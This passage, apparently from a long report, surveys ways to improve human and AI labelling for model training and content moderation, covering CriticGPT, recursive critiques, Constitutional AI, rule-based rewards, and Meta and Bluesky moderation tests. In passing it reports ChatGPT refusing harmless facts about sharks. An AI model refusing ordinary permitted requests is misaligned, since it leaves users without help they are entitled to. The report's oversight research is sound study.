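The simulations counted a decision as right if it matched the majority of labelers, so they couldn't detect a mistake that most labelers shared. Venire would probably not have helped the newspaper in Hyderabad, because moderators who had all learned the same definition of praise would not have disagreed.

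Six moderators from other forums also tried Venire for about 20 minutes each in a test queue, acting as new members of the r/ChangeMyView team. They started panels when they were unsure, and five said the predictions influenced that choice. Four took the model's agreement with them as a reason not to start a panel. That saves work, but a model with the same blind spot as a moderator can wrongly reassure them. Moderators interviewed earlier had worried that a discussion might be over by the time a panel voted. The researchers did not test the system on live decisions.

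A developer could use the same approach to decide which safety labels need a second rater. It would work less well for preference labels, where raters may disagree only because their tastes differ.

### Explanations of implied bias

*BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) targets hateful posts that contain no obvious slur and harmless posts that look hateful. In the study, 454 online workers acted as moderators and judged 30 posts. Some saw only the posts. Others also saw the name of the group a post might target, or a short explanation of the prejudice it implied, written by the researchers or by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. For harmless posts, the explanation might be that the author swore without expressing prejudice.

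The researchers' own explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the ten hardest hateful posts and 7.7 points on the ten hardest harmless ones. Median time per post rose from 10.6 seconds to about 15. Workers who saw only the name of the targeted group also took about 4 seconds longer but were no more accurate, so the extra time alone can't explain the benefit.

These gains are probably close to the most that explanations could achieve. The researchers' explanations were always right and often gave away the answer, and the same researchers decided which answers were correct. Even so, workers who saw the explanations judged only 64% of the hardest hateful posts correctly.

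The machine-written explanations were right about only 60% of those posts. The paper reports that they raised workers' accuracy by 2.4 points, but its other figures imply that accuracy stayed at about 57%. Some explanations had large effects, both good and bad. One that explained a stereotype about transgender people raised the share of workers who judged a hateful post correctly by about 20 points. When the model's explanation called another hateful post harmless, only 39.8% of workers judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who had no explanation.

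Current models would write better explanations than GPT-3.5 did, but people may check them less if they contain fewer mistakes. A moderator who sees one wrong explanation a week has less reason to stay alert than one who sees several an hour.

### Critiques by models, and trust in them

Raters can't penalise mistakes they don't notice. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out errors in computer code to raters. Contractors added subtle bugs to code written by a chatbot and recorded what they had done. Contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the ratings to train CriticGPT. The known bugs made it easier to tell whether a critique had found a real problem.

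CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs added to code than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who edited its critiques found more problems than contractors working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones than the model did by itself. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so a contractor working with the model may still miss what the model misses.

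The critic also found hundreds of errors in training answers that raters had called flawless, many of them unrelated to code. But the study measured the quality of critiques and did not train a new chatbot on the improved ratings.

Critiques may also help people judge answers they couldn't have produced. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people solved fewer exam problems than AI models did, but when they assessed critiques of the answers, they were more accurate than the models' earlier output. On one set of math problems, a small model was right 46% of the time and people assessing critiques were right 53% of the time. An accuracy of 53% is still too low for a developer to safely treat such judgments as an answer key.

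The way an AI assistant presents its help can matter as much as the quality of that help. Jain and colleagues gave fact-checkers different versions of an assistant. When it displayed its verdict, confidence and reasoning, people relied on it too much. When it showed only search results and quotations, it helped when the AI was right, without doing harm when the AI was wrong.

The researchers focused on the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about. On these, unaided people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Giving people evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. But as raters gained experience, the evidence stopped helping, and the versions that pushed a conclusion made them less accurate. A vendor would therefore have to keep testing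 its tools on experienced raters instead of relying on a trial with newcomers.

In the emissions study, people who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong suggestions than sceptics did. Asking workers to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one also led them to accept more errors, presumably because rejecting took more work. But they rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy did not fall.

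Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who corrected a machine's suggestions made more systematic errors, while people who labeled from scratch made more random ones. AI assistance could therefore lower the error rate but leave errors that do more damage in training. The problem wouldn't show up in agreement rates, but a developer could check for it by having some raters label a random sample of items without help.

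### Keeping the disagreement

Most of the remedies so far are meant to produce one correct label. Where people legitimately differ, a developer can instead record the share of raters who chose each label. If seven of ten raters call a response acceptable, the label becomes 70% acceptable and 30% harmful, and the model learns to predict those shares.

*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) compares several ways to turn people's votes into probabilities for each answer. The simplest uses the shares of the vote, so three votes to none becomes 100% and 0%. Softmax leaves some probability for an answer nobody chose. If it works directly from the vote counts, three votes to none becomes about 95% and 5%. Dawid–Skene can also supply probabilities, but these measure uncertainty about a single true answer, so a real 60–40 division of opinion can turn into near certainty on one side.

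Storing the spread of ratings is free, but measuring it accurately means paying for more raters. When seven of ten raters choose the same label, the share of the population they came from that would choose it could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%. The training experiment by Ali and colleagues gives some support for using every rating, but little for storing the full spread, since training on averages worked almost as well.

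Jury learning keeps track of who gave each label. As Koshy and colleagues describe it, Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict how each labeler would judge a comment, using the labeler's identity and demographic details. The user then chooses whose predicted judgments should count. Such models can learn from items that only one person has labeled, so they are cheaper to train than models that need several labels per item. In tests on toxicity, demographic details added little once the model had the labeler's identity.

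An invented example shows how changing the makeup of a jury can change its verdict even if no labeler changes their mind. Suppose 20% of labelers from a community would call a friendly use of a reclaimed slur harmful, compared with 70% of other labelers. On a jury of 12 with three members from the community, about 58% would call the post harmful on average. With nine members from the community, the figure falls to about 33%.

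A developer can also recruit raters by background, as the DICES researchers did when they balanced ages and ethnicities. This can prevent one group from dominating the labels, but a demographically balanced panel may still be one-sided in the views that affect its labels. In the emissions study, attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic factors did. A developer could recruit by attitude too, but it would need to know in advance which attitudes were relevant.

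### Who chooses whose view counts

None of these methods removes the need to decide whose view counts. Somebody still chooses the jury, the recruitment quotas or the weight each group receives, and a chatbot must still give one answer. A developer that disliked a jury's verdict could keep changing the jury until it got a different one.

Supporters can reply that ordinary methods already make this choice implicitly. A majority vote favours the group with the most labelers, which depends on whom the vendor recruits. Koshy and colleagues cite an argument that majority votes can reinforce the views of dominant social groups for this reason. If the developer publishes the jury's makeup before seeing the results, outsiders can at least examine it.

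Supporters can also point out that different juries can decide different things. A forum could choose its own members as jurors, and a developer that keeps each person's labels could later change how much they count without paying for new ones. This works better for a forum with its own rules than for a chatbot that serves everyone, and even a forum has to decide who counts as a member.

These replies are reasons to make the choice openly, but they don't show which choice is right. That is a political or ethical question, and more accurate predictions of each group's views can inform the answer but not settle it. The question doesn't arise for labels that have a correct answer, such as whether a program runs.

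### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Fault it targets | Quality of evidence | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Random error | Good, but gains are smaller than independence predicts | AI labels |
| Dawid–Skene | Labelers with different error rates | Moderate, from simulations and existing datasets | Toxicity labels and other tasks, not preferences |
| Hidden gold questions | Carelessness | Limited, from one small trial | AI labels |
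| Bonus pay | Low effort | One large trial found no effect, and earlier results are mixed | Neither |
| More time | Haste | Weak, because workers set their own pace | Neither |
| Guidelines and research tools | Unclear rules, lack of knowledge | Moderate | Both |
| Venire | Inconsistency | Simulations and a small trial outside live moderation | Moderation |
| BiasX | Missed or imagined prejudice | One large trial with only 30 posts | Moderation |
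| AI critiques and evidence | Errors that raters overlook | Good for accuracy at first, weak for lasting effects | AI labels |
| Keeping every rating | Loss of minority views | Limited, from one training experiment | AI labels |
| Jury learning | Hidden choice of whose view counts | Good for predicting labels, weak for better decisions | Toxicity labels |
| Recruiting by background | Labelers from a narrow group | Groups differ, but the benefit of balancing them is untested | AI labels |

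## Replacing human labels with written rules and AI judges

A developer can write rules for what makes an answer good or harmful and have a model apply them, instead of trying to improve people's labels. Anthropic published the best-known early version of this in 2022, and platforms now use similar methods to moderate posts.

### Four ways to use a written rule

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced people's harmlessness labels with a short list of principles, such as preferring the less harmful answer. The method has five steps:

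1. A chatbot that is already helpful answers a harmful prompt, for example a request for a way into a neighbour's wifi. It usually complies.
2. The researchers show the chatbot one of the principles, picked at random, and tell it to criticise its answer and rewrite it. They can repeat this with other principles.
3. They train a model on the rewritten answers.
4. That model writes two answers to each of many harmful prompts. An AI judge reads each pair alongside a principle and estimates how likely each answer is to be the better one.
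5. A reward model learns from these estimates, and reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot on its scores.

Human labels did not disappear. People's preferences had made the original chatbot helpful, and the reward model still learned helpfulness from them.

OpenAI's rule-based rewards, which Mu and colleagues tested as a replacement for raters' safety labels, split a rule into small statements that a model can check, such as "the answer contains an apology" or "the answer is judgmental". The reward is

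total score = helpfulness score + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where each p is the AI judge's probability that a statement is true of the answer, and each w is the weight of that statement. In an invented example, an apology has a weight of 0.5 and a judgmental tone has a weight of −1.5. One refusal scolds the user. Its helpfulness score is 0.6, and the judge gives it a 10% chance of containing an apology and a 90% chance of being judgmental, so its total is 0.6 + 0.05 − 1.35 = −0.7. A plain "Sorry, I can't help with that" has a helpfulness score of 0.4 and probabilities of 95% and 5%, for a total of 0.8.

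The researchers chose the weights so that sample answers ranked in the order the rule required. They also labeled about 500 answers themselves to tune the judge's instructions. The resulting model scored 97.1 on a combined measure of avoiding unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human feedback. A rule can also exclude raters' habits, such as preferring answers with a US hotline number, if the person writing it anticipates them.

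*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI taught safety policies to the chatbot itself. A model receives a prompt and the relevant policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers. An AI judge that also has the policy picks out the good examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without it. Next, it trains the model further through reinforcement learning, using a judge that can read the policy. After training, the chatbot can recall the policy when a user asks something risky.

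OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a written policy and a post and returns a decision with its reasoning. Because the policy is supplied with each post, a platform can change it and apply the new version the same day, whereas an ordinary classifier would need thousands of new labels. OpenAI cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better on complex risks, and that reasoning about every post is slow and expensive.

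| Method | When a model reads the rule | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | While producing training data | The principles and the helpfulness labels |
| Rule-based rewards | While scoring answers in training | The statements, the desired order and a small set of labels |
| Deliberative alignment | In training, for recall later | The policies |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Every time it judges an item | The policy and labels to test it with |

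### Willner's case for models that read a policy

Dave Willner was one of Facebook's original moderators, helped write its first content policies and later led trust and safety at OpenAI. In a 2024 talk, *moderating AI and moderating with AI*, he argued that public debate focuses too much on platforms' values and that platforms mainly fail at classification, which means sorting enormous numbers of posts consistently.

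Willner said a usable guideline can be at most five or six pages long, because hardly anyone can apply a hundred-page document on hate speech while making 1,000 decisions a day. Moderators read the rules, form a rough version that keeps them out of trouble with their boss, and keep using it after the rules change. When Facebook first outsourced nudity moderation to India, the guideline listed specific things to remove, plus anything else "sexually explicit", and a moderator began removing photos of people kissing and holding hands.

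He also recalled in a talk that he had asked 12 Facebook employees, who had done the work for a year, to classify child abuse images without consulting one another. They agreed only about 40% of the time. It isn't clear whether he meant agreement between pairs of people or among all 12. If he meant all 12, the figure is less alarming than it sounds, because people who each independently gave the usual answer 93% of the time would be unanimous on about 42% of images.

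Older classifiers inherit these faults because they predict what a moderator would have decided. Willner thinks RLHF has the same weakness, since it also depends on people sorting examples. He said ChatGPT at first refused to give facts about sharks because it had been trained to avoid violence.

A model can process hundreds of pages of policy at once, and boredom doesn't affect its work. Within a week or two of getting access to GPT-4, Willner and OpenAI's engineers had it matching his decisions more than 90% of the time. That result was impressive, but it shows only that GPT-4 could reproduce one expert's reading of a policy. We also can't tell how much of the agreement came from easy cases without knowing the mix of posts tested.

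The model can print a reason for each decision, which a policy writer can use to find and fix unclear wording. Oesterling and colleagues warn that these reasons may not describe how the model reached its decision. Willner answers that they are still useful, because changing the policy's wording in response to them changes the decisions. That seems right for repairing a policy, but a user who wants to know why a post came down may still get an inaccurate explanation.

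He accepted that models would be biased too, but argued that a fixed set of biases is easier to study than the biases of a workforce that turns over about every nine months. He also expected more fights about values, because a platform that applies its rules reliably can no longer blame bad outcomes on poor enforcement.

### Meta's tests of its own systems

In March 2026, Meta said that its AI systems for detecting adult sexual solicitation had found more than twice as much violating content as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It said another system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.

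Meta ran these tests itself, described them as early-stage and used its existing human review as the comparison. It did not publish the number of posts, the original error rate or the method for deciding which posts broke the rule. If the people and the AI had judged the same posts, the people would have had to miss more than half of the violations. Perhaps it is more likely that the AI searched far more content, which would benefit users but would not make it a better judge of any one post.

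The Financial Times obtained more modest figures from internal tests that covered more than one kind of content. Language models made 13% fewer errors on average than people and found 10% more violations, according to heise online's account of the newspaper's report. The solicitation result is therefore probably one of Meta's best rather than typical.

Some Meta employees told the newspaper that the company was introducing AI review too quickly. They said the models blocked or hid harmless posts and that Meta had too few ways of measuring the models' performance. Meta rejects the criticism. Both sides could be right about the errors, since a model can make fewer errors overall and still make some that no moderator would have made. But if the measurements are as limited as the employees say, the 13% figure is uncertain.

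The same report says that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for this work and told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. A new model could change decisions across all of this work at once, so Meta would need to repeat its tests. Meta also hopes to have AI handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some kinds of content by the end of 2026.

Measured accuracy also depends on whose judgments count as correct. If the experienced reviewers Meta uses for comparison made the same misreading as the people who decided past appeals, a model that learned that misreading from the appeals would look accurate.

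### Tests on Bluesky

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) ran an independent test in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, giving general-purpose models the policy of the social network Bluesky. They assembled 4,000 posts, including 1,000 picked at random. Two of the researchers labeled each post, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the labelers was high, with a kappa of 0.81.

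Among the random posts, Gemini 3.5 caught 67% of those the researchers considered harmful (its recall), compared with 12% for Bluesky's existing system. But Gemini's precision, the share of flagged posts that were harmful, was 55%, compared with 100% for Bluesky's system and 31% for GPT-5.6. The paper combines precision and recall into one score, F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Gemini scored 0.60 and Bluesky's system 0.22.

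These figures depend on roughly 25 harmful posts, so Gemini's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 84%. The low precision is again mostly because harmful posts are rare. Gemini wrongly flagged only about 13 posts in 1,000, but at that rate a platform with a million posts a day would wrongly flag about 13,000 of them daily. Whether Gemini is better than Bluesky's cautious system depends on how harmful the missed posts are and what happens to flagged ones.

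The experiment also tested how much the text of the policy helps. Models given only the labels' names and short descriptions flagged far too much. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. Bluesky had not published its human moderators' rules, so the researchers used those of Hive, whose software applies some of Bluesky's labels. The improvement fits the evidence that detailed guidelines help people, but a model can use far more detail than a person can. Meta's public policy runs to about 26,000 words, several times Willner's limit for a human moderator.

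When the researchers gave the models past decisions as examples instead of detailed rules, Gemini did almost exactly as well, with an F1 of 0.59. But the examples made the models slower and more expensive to run. This suggests that, at least for the best models, the main advantage of written rules may be that they cost less to use and are easier to revise.

Specialised safety models did worse. Llama Guard, which Meta built to screen chatbots' prompts and answers, had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts under its own rules and 0.24 under Bluesky's. The general model it was based on scored 0.44. Llama Guard was trained on a fixed set of harms, which could explain why new instructions helped so little. But Shieldstral, which was trained to follow whatever policy it receives, flagged 34% of the random posts and scored 0.13. Training a model to read policies therefore doesn't guarantee that it will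 apply them well. The study did not include gpt-oss-safeguard, so these results may not apply to that model.

Two of the general models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, usually chose the same label. Even on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, where they differed most, their agreement was 0.78 on a chance-corrected scale. Two of the researchers then looked at the cases where the models disagreed and independently judged which decision was better, with "both" and "neither" as options. The researchers often disagreed with each other, with a kappa of only 0.27. When one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, the researchers agreed on the better decision just 40% of the time.

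The 0.27 figure applies only to disputed posts, so it doesn't contradict the researchers' high agreement on the whole collection. It does complicate a popular plan in which AI judges handle the posts they agree on and people settle the rest, because the posts left for people may be the ones on which people are least consistent. A clearer rule would probably help more with those posts than another reviewer would.

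No professional moderators labeled the posts. The researchers and models judged each post without the surrounding conversation, so a rude reply between friends could have looked like an attack. Someone with Bluesky's internal guidelines might have chosen different labels as correct.

### Conflicting labels on BeaverTails

AI judges give more conflicting labels when they have less guidance. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label chatbot answers about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, as safe or unsafe. Every pair of models gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the answers, even when both came from the same company.

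As with moderators, a conflict must involve an error only if the answer has one correct label. The dataset came without detailed guidelines, so some conflicts were probably different reasonable readings of "unsafe". The models, from the GPT-4o and Qwen families, were also small or are now old. Newer judges given a full policy might agree more often.

Oesterling and colleagues infer that a new group of people would disagree with the original labels even more, perhaps changing 3,000 to 6,000 of them. They base this on earlier studies in which models disagreed less than people did, not on having people relabel the dataset. The 10–20% range resembles the disagreement rates among Reddit's volunteer moderators, though the material is too different for a close comparison.

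### One judge's mistakes

Replacing human moderators with an AI judge changes how mistakes are distributed. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 posts fall under an ambiguous clause that 30% of moderators misread, so they wrongly remove about 3,000 posts. If every affected user appeals and a different moderator reviews each appeal, 70% of those posts are restored and 900 stay down.

Now suppose one AI judge replaces all the moderators and has the same 30% chance of misreading the clause. The average number of mistakes before appeals is still 3,000, but the actual number is either zero or 10,000. If the judge misreads the clause and also hears the appeals, it restores nothing. If a developer uses that judge to produce training labels, collecting more labels won't correct the mistake.

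Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their errors may well be correlated. The agreement between Gemma and Qwen could mean that both were usually right, or that they made the same mistakes.

However, a single judge's mistake is much easier to correct than a workforce's. Once somebody finds it, the platform can change a sentence in the rules, run the judge over all 10,000 posts again and restore the ones it wrongly removed. With a workforce, the platform would have to retrain thousands of people and pay them to repeat the work.

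This could have helped the newspaper in Hyderabad, although a judge that faithfully applied Meta's internal definition of praise would still have removed the post, as both moderators did. Willner points out that policy writers have always had to guess how moderators would react to their wording, while a model lets them test a draft immediately. Meta could have run the definition over a few hundred old news reports, noticed that it removed accurate journalism, and defined "reporting on" before the rule took effect. But someone would have had to include news reports in the test and decide that they should stay up.

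AI review can greatly reduce people's exposure to graphic content. RTÉ's *Meta says AI rollout will reduce reliance on external vendors* reports that Meta plans to give AI work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content, although people will still review some content. Willner compared improving moderators' conditions to designing a better radiation suit when a robot could do the job. The comparison is persuasive for routine decisions, even though the change also puts people out of work. But to check whether its AI judge recognises torture, a platform still needs people to label examples of it. Far fewer people would have to do this, but a larger share of what they saw might be severe or disputed.

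People also still make the decisions with the greatest consequences, such as final appeals over lost accounts at Meta. If Meta assigns too few people to these decisions, or judges those people on speed, the problems of human moderation will return where errors do the most damage.

### Answers that no rule settles

Some judgments are hard to turn into rules. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. A model wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

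The first scores were a poor answer key because researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. After the discussions, they agreed 68% of the time on the choices they felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would match the label on these pairs 77% of the time.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. This is barely distinguishable from chance, because with 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% in about 95% of tests. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance although they were among the best on general tests of AI agents, so general ability doesn't seem to make a model agree with the labels.

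The gap between 60% and 77% calls for caution. The human figure is an estimate that combines scores from different people, and where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs that answered different research questions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model had used little reasoning and no web search. The labels are also opinions about research that nobody had carried out, so the model may occasionally have been right when it disagreed with the experts.

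Models do much better when an experiment can settle the question. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight research problems, and a separate program ran them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same result. The two studies tested different skills and models, but they suggest that the weakness models showed in *TASTE* is not a general inability to do research. When the only standard is what experts prefer, a developer has to collect those preferences, and the experts may disagree.

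OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has moved towards relying on the models' judgment. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

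Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the update removed much of the detailed guidance on style but kept firm safety boundaries. So OpenAI still relies on rules where a mistake could be dangerous. It may have dropped the style rules because its models now write well without them. Even so, the company accepts that no list of instructions will cover everything.

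An AI judge that scores answers against "care" or "human agency" has to interpret those words, and two judges could do so differently. Worked examples can narrow the range of interpretations, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Someone at OpenAI would have to choose the right answers for harder examples, and careful people inside the company would probably disagree on some of them.
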